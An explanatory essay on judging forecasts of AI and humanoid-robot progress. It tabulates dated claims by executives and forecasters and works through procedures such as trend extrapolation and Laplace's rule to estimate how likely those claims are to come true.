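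At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that Optimus would do "simple tasks" in factories by the end of the year and that Tesla would "probably" be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027. Jensen Huang claimed the same month that humanoids would reach human-level ability in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Huang was almost certainly wrong, since Delo reported at the end of November that robots could still barely fold bed linen. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said at Davos that no humanoid company had any idea how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. His claim is hard to grade, because Agility's warehouse robots already do simple but useful work.

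In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that robot dexterity will remain "pathetic" "beyond 2036", but he limits the prediction to the period before 1 January 2036, so a highly dexterous robot hand that appeared in June 2036 wouldn't prove him wrong. He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems". If a safe one appears, he could argue that its legs are a new type.

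Forecasters on Metaculus have become more optimistic about cheap general-purpose robots. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* gave a 74% chance that such a robot, able to learn tasks from video, would cost less than $20,000, up from 42% the previous October. Their reasons include falling Chinese prices and the fact that many robots already cost less than that, but a robot must also be general-purpose and able to learn from video to count.

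A recent wave of LEAP covered robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the panel's full list of questions and forecasts, which is worth checking for a relevant question before relying on a manufacturer's date. For driverless cars, the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a LEAP question about the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide, which is a better measure of deployment than the number of cities where they operate.

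| Who | Date made | Claim | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Humanoids match human-level ability | End of 2026 | An independent test on tasks fixed in advance |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2026 | Optimus does "simple tasks" in factories | End of 2026 | An outside inspection that rules out teleoperation |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 90,000 humanoids shipped in the year | End of 2026 | A full-year count from a source named in advance |
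| Metaculus users | October 2025 | A machine builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | March 2027 (median) | The site's ruling |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2026 | Tesla "probably" sells humanoids to the public | End of 2027 | Deliveries to buyers outside the company |
| Wang Xiaogang, Daxiao | March 2026 | A "ChatGPT moment" | March 2028 at the earliest | A test in unfamiliar places, or a sales threshold |
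| Hyundai | Reported October 2026 | Capacity for 30,000 Atlas robots a year | "By 2028" | An audit of the production line |
| Wang He, Galbot | Reported October 2026 | The same "moment" could come | Before the end of 2028 | A test in unfamiliar places |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | 74% chance of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns from video | Before 2030 | The site's ruling |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in the year | End of 2030 | The same source as for 2026 |
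| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Reported October 2026 | Humanoids can do up to 80% of household tasks | About 2036 | A fixed list of chores in new homes |
| Rodney Brooks | March 2025 | Deployable dexterity still "pathetic" beside human hands | 1 January 2036 | A hand test such as finding a key in a bag by touch |

### A procedure for weighing a claim

1. Restate the claim so that two people who disagree about AI would settle it the same way. Keep the speaker's hedges. If it has a weak and a strong reading, weigh them separately.
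2. Find out how similar claims turned out. The closest matches come from the same kind of speaker, look about as far ahead, and concern the same kind of achievement (a demonstration, a product or deployment).
3. Note what the speaker stands to gain. A robot maker who says that robot butlers are out of reach deserves more weight than one who says they are imminent.
4. Extend the measured trend, if there is one, at a fast and a slow rate.
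5. Adjust the date or the probability, but only once for each reason. A record of executives' missed dates already includes the effect of their interests.
6. Write down which result, by which date, would raise or lower the estimate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected progress to be much too slow, experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders slightly too fast. For company leaders' claims about software, he writes, it would have worked well to expect in six to 18 months what they promised in six. Jessica Taylor, by contrast, marked most of the public claims about 2025 as too optimistic. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because a grader marks a forecast wrong if it comes true a year late, even though it was nearly right for planning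 purposes.

Todd's rule is harder to apply to longer forecasts. In September 2026, OpenAI's automated researcher was forecast for March 2028, 18 months away. Allowing up to a year's delay gives a range of March 2028 to March 2029, but allowing up to three times the original wait extends the range to March 2031. Todd's evidence covers 18 months of forecasts and includes no outcomes that far ahead, so we can't use it to tell which range is more accurate.

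### A software scenario due in 24 months

Suppose a research group publishes a scenario on 1 January 2027 in which AI "does the work of a software team" within 24 months. A checkable version might be that by 1 January 2029, an AI system working without help completes software projects that take a skilled person three months (about 500 hours), with an 80% success rate.

The record of *AI 2027* is the closest match. Progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 ran at about 75% of the forecast pace on a plain average. At that pace, 24 months of predicted progress take 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 months, so the date moves to 1 September 2029. The 65% figure that the AI Futures Project prefers gives about 37 months, or early 2030. The research group gains attention from a dramatic scenario, but so did the AI Futures Project with *AI 2027*, so this incentive doesn't justify a further discount.

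The best published 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026, and going from there to 500 hours takes 7.3 doublings:

| Doubling time | Three-month projects at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2028 |
| Four months | October 2028 |
| 196 days | April 2030 |

If the four-month trend holds, the deadline would be met with a little to spare, while the record suggests it would be missed by eight months. A forecaster might reasonably judge that the median is mid-2029 and that the chance of success by the deadline is about 40%. The 75% discount measures how far one particular scenario ran ahead of events, so it would have made less sense if the scenario had been slower than the trend to begin with.

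A good date for checking the estimate is 1 January 2028. By then, the 80% horizon would be about 95 hours if it doubles every four months, and about 26 hours if it doubles every 196 days. A result above 95 hours would justify raising the 40% estimate, and one below 26 hours would justify lowering it a lot. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long, so the forecaster also has to name a tester who is building longer tasks.

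### An executive's date for a robot

Tesla could fulfil a weak reading of Musk's prediction about selling humanoids by delivering a few to selected buyers. Even odds seem reasonable for that, because it is largely within Tesla's control and 1X already rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. A more useful prediction is that before 1 January 2028 at least 1,000 households will receive an Optimus that passes the earlier 100-chore test without a remote operator.

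None of the 18 executive predictions about driverless cars that were due by the end of 2025 had come true. Laplace's rule turns such a record into a probability by adding one to the successes and two to the trials:

(0 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 1/20 = 5%.

The additions keep a run of failures from producing a forecast of 0%. They follow from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

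The 18 predictions all depended on the same technology, so they count as only about four independent ones. With four, the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%, more than three times the original figure.

The technology has also changed. Executives made those promises by March 2017, before developers could train robots with vision-language-action models, and the promises were about cars. If each of the four therefore counts as only half a failure, the probability rises to 25%. If they count for nothing, it rises to the starting assumption of 50%, which is far too high for a claim with so many conditions. A forecaster who instead thinks ambitious dated claims normally come true about one time in five, and gives that belief the weight of five past cases, would start with one success in five. Adding the four failures gives one success in nine, or 11%.

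Musk has missed six dates for driverless Teslas, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. His record is more relevant than other executives' promises, but it gives a higher probability than 5% because it contains fewer cases. The rule accounts for the number of cases, but the forecaster has to judge their relevance.

No measured trend covers whole chores in strangers' homes, but there is one for robot prices. Delo reports that the average price of one Chinese company's humanoids fell by 72% in two years, or by half about every 13 months. But the average can also fall because a company sells more small models, and a cheap robot may still be unable to unload a dishwasher. A probability of about 10% seems fair for the strong reading, leaving aside a sudden breakthrough.

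Musk's claim about factories can be checked early. If outsiders can't confirm by spring 2027 that Optimus does simple tasks without an operator, the 10% should fall to a few percent. If Optimus completed 80 of 100 chores in unfamiliar homes in an independent test, the estimate should rise considerably. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* rightly excludes scripted and teleoperated robots, but it scores whichever robot does each task best. A test of Musk's claim would have to use a single model for every task.

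Laplace's rule estimates the chance that an executive meets the predicted date. Even if that chance is low, the robot may still arrive later, as driverless taxis did after years of missed dates.

### When a trend breaks

A forecaster could have used Laplace's rule every January from 2012 to estimate the chance that a company would open driverless rides to the public that year. The estimate would have started at 50% and fallen after each year without a launch, reaching 10% in January 2020. Waymo opened its rides that October. A forecaster who relies only on past failures will always give the lowest probability of success just before the first success.

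Extending a trend has the same weakness. The record on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% to 50.3% in a single announcement. Todd's March 2025 article drew accusations of hype, but he now finds that the figures he gave for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were too low. Trends can also slow. The 32-month calculation assumes a constant pace, whereas the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to weaken.

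Forecasters sometimes rely on the wrong quantity, as the State of AI Report did when it used customer demand to predict investment in humanoids.

A forecaster can allow for a break in the trend by giving it its own probability. Suppose a breakthrough in robot learning has a 10% chance of happening each year, and one during 2027 would raise the chance that the strong Optimus claim comes true from 10% to 50%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%. These numbers are invented, and specialists disagree about the real values. According to Newsroom America, Agility's Jonathan Hurst says the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?* reports on a conference debate in which most experts agreed that human-level fine manipulation still needs significant research.

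The size of this allowance depends heavily on the deadline. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is 10% during 2027 but about 61% over the nine years to the start of 2036. A sceptic can therefore reject Musk's date mainly on the record of missed dates. Brooks's prediction about robot hands has to hold through nine more years of research, so it depends much more on his argument that robots won't become dexterous without a good sense of touch.
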